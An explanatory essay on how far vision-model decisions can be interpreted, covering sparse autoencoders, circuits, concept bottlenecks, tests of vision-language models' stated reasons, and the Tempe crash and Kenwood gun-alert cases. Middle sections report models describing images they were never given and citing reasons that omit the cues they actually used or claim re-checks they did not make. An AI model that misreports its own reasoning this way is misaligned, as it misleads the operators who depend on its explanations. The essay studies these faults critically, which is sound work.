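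Sparse autoencoders look for thousands of features at once. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes the usual form. Let h be the list of numbers that a layer produces for one patch. The autoencoder turns h into a much longer list z, then tries to rebuild h from it:

z = max(0, W_e(h − b)),  ĥ = W_d z + b′

Here W_e and W_d are tables of weights, and b and b′ are constants. Training minimises

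‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, and the second penalises large entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers hope that the few nonzero entries for a patch of rim will represent things like "curved metal edge".

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports valid and interpretable features in image encoders, image generators and models that combine images with text. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) tested whether the label depends on such features. Sharma trained a classifier on aircraft photographs and an autoencoder on the classifier's last stage, then suppressed selected features and recorded how the logits and the margin changed. Several features matched recognisable parts of aircraft and were relevant to the class. Others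 mixed several things and were poor at showing exactly where on the aircraft the evidence lay.

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found the network's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types on artificial data whose 3,200 true features were known. Three types accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data, which would normally be considered reasonable, but found almost none of the features (one found three). The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were more common than others, TopK found 43% and the other types 7% to 9%, mostly the features with the strongest signals. Real images contain both rare and common features, so an autoencoder trained on belt footage could easily find "wet rubber" and miss "half-crushed pull tab".

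Features can also be misnamed. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* warns that the photographs that produce a feature's highest outputs can mislead when the feature doesn't belong to one place in the image. If a feature responds on the rim but depends on the whole scene, a person who looks only at the highlighted rims will give it the wrong name.

Feature visualisation has a similar weakness, which Geirhos and others have pointed out. Olah and colleagues argue that a synthetic picture shows cause and effect, because everything in it is there to raise the unit's output. This is true of the synthetic picture but may not be true of photographs, because the synthetic picture looks unlike any photograph and may drive the unit through connections that photographs hardly use. Someone could even add such connections on purpose, so that the visualisation shows flowers while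 the unit still responds to cans. Olah and colleagues partly guard against this by comparing each synthetic picture with real photographs, and an engineer should never rely on the synthetic picture alone.

### Better models are not easier to read

Zimmermann and colleagues concluded in 2023 that more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret. They tested 80 units from each of nine models. For each unit, they showed people some photographs it responded to strongly and others it responded to weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would also get a strong response.

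Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found a flaw in that task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026). They replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should have dropped to chance, 50% correct, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by working out what the unit did *not* respond to. ResNet-50 had looked more interpretable in the original study, where people scored 83% for it and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the scores from the mid-ranking photographs puts the transformer ahead, with about 26 points to ResNet-50's 23.

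Their own study has no wrong option to eliminate. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it responded, and a synthetic picture. They then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected a response. The features came from sparse autoencoders of the TopK type, which turned the 768 numbers per patch in the larger models into 7,680 features with at most 38 active at once. On a scale where guessing gives about 50 and a perfect click gives 100, the scores were:

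| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71.0 |

The features of the older, label-trained network were the easiest to locate, and people's written descriptions of them agreed more with each other. People felt most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest score, so a feature can seem to pass the recognition test when people have misread it.

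Colin and colleagues scored the clicks against a RISE heatmap, which can itself be wrong, but rescoring them with another method left the order of the models broadly the same. Six models are too few to establish their claim that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs. For one task, outlining objects, the correlations between the two ran from −0.54 to −0.77, which looks more like a possible trade-off than no relation. The features that people found easiest came from models whose features respond to small, well-defined regions, and a supplier could try to train for that.

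### How much of a decision researchers can account for

The car circuit explains one unit, but not how the network detects wheels from pixels or how the car signal leads to a label. Even the well-studied curve detectors have many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues could not explain.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, tried to find everything a vision transformer needs to produce one label. For a label such as "zebra", they paired each photograph of a zebra with a copy in which software had replaced the animal with plausible background. They then went through the connections between the network's components one by one, replacing the signal on each with the signal from the zebra-free copy. If the score for "zebra" barely changed, they left the replacement in place. The connections that still carried the original signal at the end formed the circuit.

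For a standard transformer, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for near-perfect accuracy on the chosen class. But the circuit formed by these connections can leave out part of the decision, because the other connections still run and carry signals from a picture with the original background. If a detector relied partly on wet rubber, connections outside the circuit would still supply that part of the score, and the circuit would seem to be only about the can. The circuit is also a list of unlabeled connections, so nobody can tell from the list whether they carry "rim" or "shiny".

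A class can also have more than one such list. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for the same class with different photographs, two circuits shared 60% to 80% of all the connections found in either. They think the network contains several overlapping routes to the same answer. An engineer who finds one circuit for "can" has therefore found a sufficient route, but cutting it might not stop the detector from finding cans.

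The circuits do support useful predictions. CLIP can mislabel a photograph if someone writes a misleading word on it. Żukowska and colleagues found the circuits that carry the effect of the written word and damped the signals along them. This cut the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on normal photographs fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Damping random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. A circuit can therefore pass the dependence test, and to some extent the prediction test, while failing the recognition test. The car circuit does well on the recognition test but covers only a fragment of the network. None of these studies fully explains a single label in terms of features that a person would recognise.

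### Building the reason into the network

Instead of hunting for features afterwards, a designer can force the network to use features that have names or examples attached.

A prototype network stores a set of small patches from its training pictures. It compares every part of a new image with each stored patch, keeps the best match for each, and adds the matches up:

z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_ks_k

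Here, s is the similarity to a stored patch and w is that patch's weight. If the best match to a stored rim has a similarity of 0.8 and a weight of 1.5, it contributes 1.2 to the logit for "can". If the best match to a stored tab has a similarity of 0.5 and a weight of 1.0, it contributes 0.5, so the logit is 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7. The operator gets the explanation "this part looks like that part of a training picture", and the contributions add up exactly to the logit.

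The least reliable part of this explanation is the similarity score s, because it compares two lists of numbers from the network's last layers, and the earlier layers that produce them remain opaque. Two patches can score as similar because both have wet rubber beside the metal, while the operator sees two rims and assumes that the rims are what match. Painting over the rubber and recomputing s would show whether the rubber was responsible, so the built-in reason needs the same editing test as a heatmap.

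Concept whitening changes a layer in the middle of an ordinary network. It first transforms the layer's outputs so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread out. It then rotates them so that the first output is highest for pictures people have marked "rim", the second for pictures marked "pull tab", and so on. An engineer can then read the amount of "rim" from one number. But the layer also has unnamed outputs, which later layers can use.

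A concept bottleneck model closes that route. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) sets out, it has two parts:

ĉ = g(x),  ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first part, g, turns the image x into scores for named concepts, such as "metal", "cylindrical" and "rim". The second part, f, computes the label only from those scores. The training images need annotations for every concept as well as for the label, but the operator can then read the scores, correct a wrong one and have f recompute the label.

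### The cost of a short list, and what leaks around it

A bottleneck can only be as accurate as its list of concepts allows. Suppose 80 drinks cans and 20 food tins on the belt are all metal and cylindrical and have a rim. Even with perfect concept scores, f can do no better than label all 100 as cans, which is right 80% of the time. To avoid this limit, some designs also give f other information from the image. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting such designs to their concepts alone can cut accuracy substantially. But when f uses the other information, the named concepts may have little influence on the label.

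Some bottleneck models do *better* than their concepts should allow, even without an extra route. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures the surplus:

leakage = max(accuracy − best possible accuracy with true concepts, 0)

If the belt model gets 92 of those 100 objects right, its leakage is 12 percentage points. The extra information usually comes from the exact value of a concept score. For example, the model might give "rim" a score of 0.95 on drinks cans and 0.85 on food tins. The operator reads both as "has a rim", while f separates them at 0.90. If the operator sees 0.85 on a tin, which does have a rim, and corrects the score to 1, the label changes from "tin", which was right, to "can". *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that human corrections can reduce accuracy in this way.

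The hidden information may have nothing to do with the concept's name. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that classifies people as male or female encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". This doesn't reduce accuracy, so nobody would notice it from the results.

Rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 before computing the label removes the difference between 0.95 and 0.85. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), leakage is weaker with yes-or-no values but still happens. For instance, a model could switch on an irrelevant concept such as "transparent" whenever it processes a drinks can, and use that concept as a code for "drinks can".

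*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for this by shuffling the concept annotations among the training images, so that a picture of a frog may carry the concepts of a lorry, and retraining the model. If the labels depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The paper's own model showed no leakage in these tests. A popular type of model that needs no human concept annotations leaked strongly, because the label depended on fine differences in its concept scores.

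Leakage measures can mislead, just as the models can. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the true concept does. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.0523 and a probabilistic version 0.1084. Another design scored only 0.0017, but that was because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. These figures come from a single training run, so small differences between the other designs mean little.

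A bottleneck passes the recognition test by construction. It also passes a narrow version of the dependence test, since the label depends on a number called "rim", though it may not depend on actual rims. With leakage, the bottleneck fails the prediction test exactly when the operator tries to use the explanation.

### Asking a model why it said "can"

A vision-language model can give a reason without being specially designed to. If a user shows it the frame and asks why the object is a can, it may answer, "It has a metallic cylindrical body and a pull tab." People often describe cans this way, so the sentence is a probable continuation whether or not the tab affected the label.

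Models can produce such descriptions without a picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying the images. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions of the kind that testers commonly use raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

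The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the held-out questions, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, and some of its written explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. A right answer with a convincing visual reason is therefore weak evidence that the model used the image. A different test is needed to show whether models ignore images when they have them.

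### Changing the picture and asking again

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons by planting or finding a cue that sways its answer, then checking whether the explanation acknowledges relying on it. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) did this with twelve models in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. In one task, the models classified birds as water birds or land birds, and the background often pointed to the wrong answer. Depending on the model, 41% to 94% of the explanations acknowledged relying on the background. In another task, the models judged whether celebrities had blond hair. Blond hair is more common among the women in the image collection, and most models were less accurate on blond men and non-blond women. Many explanations mentioned gender, but only 0% to 1% acknowledged relying on it.

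Gender changed accuracy by at most ten percentage points, so in most cases it probably made no difference and there was nothing to acknowledge. But the rates of acknowledgment were so close to zero that the explanations must have left gender out even when it did matter. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention a cue when it sounds reasonable to rely on. A thicker outline around one of two objects also swayed some answers, and the explanations hardly ever mentioned that either. For the belt, the worrying cues are those that don't sound reasonable, such as wet rubber, rather than sensible ones such as a pull tab.

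A more direct test edits the very feature that the model cites. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, automated the procedure:

1. Ask the model a question about a picture, then ask for its reason.
2. Pick out a visual feature that the reason cites.
3. Use an image editor to change that feature, and check that the rest of the picture stayed much the same.
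4. Ask the same question about the edited picture, and judge whether the new answer and the new reason both fit it.

In one example, a model based its answer on the strings of a racket. When the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface like a paddle's, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

A model can pass without changing its answer. If someone paints out a can's pull tab and the model answers "can, because of the rim", it passes, since the rim is still good evidence. It fails if it answers "can, because of the pull tab". Across 300 picture-question pairs, the best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave both a fitting answer and a fitting reason 60% of the time. The others did so between 44% and 57% of the time. Answers fitted the edited picture more often than reasons did, so models sometimes updated the answer but still cited evidence that was gone.

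Another language model did the judging. It matched the shared verdict of two human annotators in 83 of the 88 cases where they agreed, but switching to a different judge lowered the best score from 0.60 to 0.54. The bigger limitation is that the score is hard to interpret. A model may fail because it misperceived the edited picture rather than because it misreported its reasons. And a model that switches its stated reason from "tab" to "rim" gets the full score even if neither affected its answer. Ding and colleagues say that a pass shows only that their edits exposed no inconsistency. To apply the dependence test properly, an operator would also need the probability of "can" before and after the edit, which many hosted models don't provide.

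### "Let me check the image again"

Reasoning models often include remarks about looking at the picture again in their reasoning. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether such remarks have any effect. They let a model reason about a picture, then added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to its text while swapping the picture for a similar one with a different correct answer, and let the model continue writing.

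Most models answered as if the picture had not changed. The largest reasoning version of Qwen3-VL answered 88.8% of questions about the second picture correctly when it started fresh, but only 34.1% after a swap. Models trained to reason at length did worse than their counterparts without that training. In one pair of the same size, accuracy fell by 48.3 percentage points for the reasoning model and 17.9 for the other.

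The researchers then changed only where the request to look again appeared, moving it from the model's own text to a new message from the user, and accuracy on the swapped pictures rose from 34.1% to 85.4%. So the model could use the new picture even after all that reasoning, but the sentence about checking in its own text didn't make it do so. The experiment is somewhat artificial, because the researchers wrote that sentence themselves and pictures don't normally change halfway through an answer. It also covers only models with public weights, since Shi and colleagues could not swap pictures this way inside hosted ones. Still, an operator who wants a second look at a doubtful can should ask for it in a new message and give no weight to a remark in the model's reasoning that it has already checked.

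### Training models to give better reasons

Training can reduce some of these faults. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) showed models each question with the right picture, a blank one and two kinds of wrong picture, and trained them to decline unless the picture was right. Before training, the models answered without valid evidence 45% to 88% of the time. Afterwards they did so 3% to 18% of the time, and never when the picture was blank. Most of the remaining errors came from wrong pictures of the right kind, such as another person's X-ray. The models also began to decline some questions that came with the right picture.

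This makes an answer more likely to depend on the image, but it doesn't make the stated reason more accurate. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) points out that a model can reach a correct answer through steps that don't match the image.

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, aimed at the reasoning itself. They computed a saliency map that traces how information from the picture reaches the answer by way of the written reasoning. People had drawn boxes around the parts of each picture that matter for the question, and training rewarded the model for

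(saliency inside the box) / (saliency in the whole picture)

Gong and colleagues report more faithful reasoning and better performance. The reward is a sensible way to discourage a model from using the background, but it measures agreement with people's idea of where the evidence is. A model that is wrong about the can because of something on the can itself would still get the full reward. The heatmap is also a simplification that counts only direct contributions, and its makers accept that it may be less faithful than slower methods. Rewarding a model for where its heatmap falls may improve the heatmap without improving the reasoning, so the result should be checked by editing the pictures again, using features that weren't used in training.

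## What was learned from failures of deployed detectors

When a detector fails in use, investigators can seldom alter the image and run the model again, as researchers do, so they work from logs, video and interviews. A fatal crash in Arizona and a false gun alert at a school in Maryland are unusually well documented. In both cases, it was much easier to establish what followed from the wrong label than why the system produced it.

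### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates the causes of transport accidents without assigning blame.

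The car, a modified Volvo, had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its software combined their data to label each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away, but it never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
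|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
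| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

According to the record, each of these labels came from radar or lidar, and none from the cameras alone. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact, after most of the label changes had happened. The crash is therefore not a clean example of an image classifier failing, but the software had the same problem as a belt detector whose label keeps changing.

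### How a new label erased her movement

Flicker is usually a nuisance, and smoothing can reduce it. In Tempe, a design choice in the software that predicted each object's path made flicker dangerous.

That software used an object's label to assign it a typical goal, such as continuing along a traffic lane. It combined the goal with the object's tracking history, the places where the sensors had already detected it. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded this history. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software did not treat such an object as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

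Each time Uber's software gave Herzberg a new label, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not work out how fast she was crossing. Suppose a person is 6.14 metres to one side of a car's path and, a tenth of a second later, 6.00 metres. The two positions give a walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, so she will reach the path in about 4.3 seconds. Software that has only the second position cannot calculate a speed, and predicts that she will stay 6 metres away.

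A wrong label could lead to a wrong prediction even when it was steady, so losing the history was only part of the problem. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had stayed the same long enough for a short history to build up, yet the software predicted that Herzberg would travel along the left lane, as vehicles and bicycles generally do. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only for someone it had continually labelled a pedestrian. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the tracking history when a label changes.

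The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. The NTSB's figures for the car's speed and braking limits imply that it needed about 40 metres to stop. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it would have had 48 metres and needed about 42, so a correct prediction then could barely have prevented the crash if the car had braked at once.

Uber's software held back from braking for one second, a delay Uber had designed because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It then sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

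The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause; she had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber's set-up switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever the car drove itself. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement.

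### What the crash record leaves unexplained

The published timeline contains labels but no scores. A reader can't tell whether "other" scored slightly or much higher than "vehicle", or what in the lidar data made the difference. The label "bicycle" is understandable because there was a bicycle, but "vehicle" has no obvious source.

The NTSB says the software never labelled Herzberg a "pedestrian" because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. This is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's own description of the software, which could predict such a crossing for anyone it kept labelling a pedestrian. The missing allowance better explains why the software predicted the wrong path for her than why it gave her the wrong label.

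The rule that discarded the history, by contrast, does well on all three tests of an interpretable reason. A person can understand it, the predicted path depended on it, and an engineer can use it to forecast trouble for any moving object whose label keeps changing. But engineers wrote that rule, and it explains only what the car did with the labels. The playback of sensor data that Uber gave the investigators shows what the sensors recorded but not what each label depended on. Finding that out would require changing the saved data, for instance by removing the bicycle, and running the classifier again.

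### The Kenwood alert

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection system flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating crisps. The system searches images from thousands of school cameras for people and the objects around them.

The school system published this sequence in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

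- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issues an alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06: two school safety officials and a police facilitator review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17: the principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because school hours are over.
- 7:23: the first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Allen told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed and searched him, and found only the crisp packet.

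### Rival explanations of one alert

Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the colouring of the packet and the way Allen was holding it. He said the image still looked like a gun to most people, but Allen, who had seen it, said it looked like a bag of chips. The company declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy.

According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's Inspector General for Education instead found that the system had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the packet itself. The hand held an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. This finding seems inconsistent with the school system's assurance that alerts are based "on objects, not individuals", because the hand is part of a person.

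Lighting and hand position are both plausible explanations, but without a test they are a person's guesses about what the network responded to. Omnilert could test them by recolouring the packet in the saved image without changing the hand, then turning the hand without changing the packet, and recording the score each time.

The inspector general also looked into complaints that the system singles out pupils of colour and found no evidence of bias, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The Banner reports the finding as saying that the software doesn't consider race or gender and focuses only on a moving object. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, remains unconvinced. That argument doesn't settle the matter, because a network can make more mistakes on one group even if race isn't an input. Low contrast between a hand and a dark object might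 be enough to cause such mistakes. But a single false alert isn't evidence of a pattern either. A proper test would film people with different skin tones holding the same objects in the same light, and compare the scores.

### After the cancellation

The detector's mistake and the armed response had different causes. The detector flagged a harmless object, and Omnilert's monitoring staff, who saw the image first, passed it on. The local reviewers then recognised the error within about two minutes, using only the picture and a short video, with no explanation from the model.

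The next failure was in communication. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general noted that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training school executives and police twice a year. WMAR reports a further finding that the school system loses control over alert notifications once police are involved.

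Charles County, another Maryland district, sends the alerts only to its security team. The district's security director told the Banner that there had been no false positives, but did not say how the district defines one.

Government Technology reported that the school superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do". Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed. These statements are defensible if the detector's job is only to pass doubtful images to people, but then those people and their text messages are part of the system, and its reliability depends on them too.

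In November 2026, Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials. According to their lawyers' summary, *Omnilert* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), the complaint alleges that Omnilert was negligent, that the principal sent on a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active, and that police unlawfully stopped and searched the students. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, reports a further allegation that the arriving officers had not seen the cancellation. The students want damages and a court order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts and communicating cancellations.

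The lawyers' press release, *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), says that the alert gave a 90% probability of a gun and that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. If the figure is right, it was a poor guide to whether there was a gun, because nine in ten alerts with a score of 0.90 are real guns only if the detector is calibrated for schools, where guns are extremely rare.

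### What case reports cannot count

According to The Baltimore Banner, the system has sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The other alerts were not necessarily errors, since some may have been for toy guns, which a detector could reasonably flag. The figure also leaves out guns that the detector missed. ArcaMax reported that an Omnilert system failed to detect the weapon in a school shooting in Nashville in January 2025, but one case is not enough to calculate a miss rate.

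Even an excellent detector would produce mostly false alerts in this setting. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras. If the software checked one image per camera per second for ten hours a day, it would process 342 million images daily. At one false alarm per 100 million images, it would raise more than three false alarms a day, and on nearly all days there would be no gun in any of the county's schools.

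The Tempe crash report also doesn't show how often labels switched back and forth without causing harm. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the switching may have happened on many of those trips. A single case was enough to expose the discarded history, because a design fault exists whether or not it has hurt anyone. But estimating how often a detector errs requires counting its successes as well.

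### Should a detector have to give reasons?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against building an opaque model and explaining it afterwards, at least when a mistake could seriously harm someone. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is right in 90% of cases, a user doesn't know whether to trust it in a particular case. Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate, and proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well.

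Her best evidence comes from tables of meaningful facts, such as a defendant's age and previous convictions, where a few short rules can match a complicated model. A single pixel has no such meaning, and interpretable designs for images still have opaque early layers, so her condition is harder to meet for a gun detector than for a model that uses such tables. Tempe also shows a limit of the proposal, because a readable rule helps only if somebody looks for the situation in which it fails. The rule that discarded the tracking history was readable, and it was still in the car.

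The philosopher Alex John London thinks that tested reliability can be enough, even when no one can explain how a system works. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium works is still uncertain. Trials justify such treatments, while confident theories about how a treatment works have often turned out to be wrong. London would therefore require rigorous evidence that a system is accurate at a specific task, and would allow its use only for that task. On this view, a belt operator who has checked the detector against thousands of hand-sorted cans doesn't also need to know how it works.

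A test covers only the conditions it samples. For example, a chest X-ray network missed almost every case of edema at a new hospital. London's restriction to tested uses partly addresses this problem, but a new lamp or camera can change the conditions without anyone noticing.

Rare disasters are a harder problem for him. If n trials pass without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

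(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Even 50,000 trips without a death would therefore be consistent with a rate of one death in about 17,000 trips, which is far too high for a car. When failures are rare and grave, studying the design may be the only practical way to find a fault before it kills someone. A defender of London could fairly answer that this is a reason to inspect the design but not to attach a heatmap to every output, since heatmaps have a poor record of helping people notice wrong labels.

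John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), argue that it is a double standard to expect better reasons from machines than from people. People can't explain their own recognition either. A worker who says "it has a pull tab" gives a sensible justification but has no access to what their visual system did. We accept such reasons from judges and doctors without asking about their neurons, even though people are often mistaken about why they made a decision.

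Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations do justify a stricter standard for algorithms, and they applied the argument to automated transport. The Tempe crash suggests one reason for a stricter standard. Uber's other test cars of the same model ran the same software, so they had the same fault, whereas human drivers' mistakes vary from person to person.

After the detector's error at Kenwood, investigators could ask the principal how the cancellation went unnoticed, compare the answer with the timeline and the way a phone displays messages, and recommend a specific change. The principal's memory may be imperfect, but they could check the answer. They could get no comparable answer from the detector, which is why two incompatible accounts of its error still circulate.

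Zerilli and colleagues are probably right that a sentence of justification from the detector would add little, given how easily vision-language models produce plausible ones. But a detector can be rerun on the same image with one thing changed, and it seems fair to ask for that test even though no security guard could provide it. The company would have to keep the image, the score and the exact version of the model, and let an outsider run altered copies of the image through it. For the Kenwood alert, a few dozen edited images might be enough to tell whether the packet or the hand set it off.
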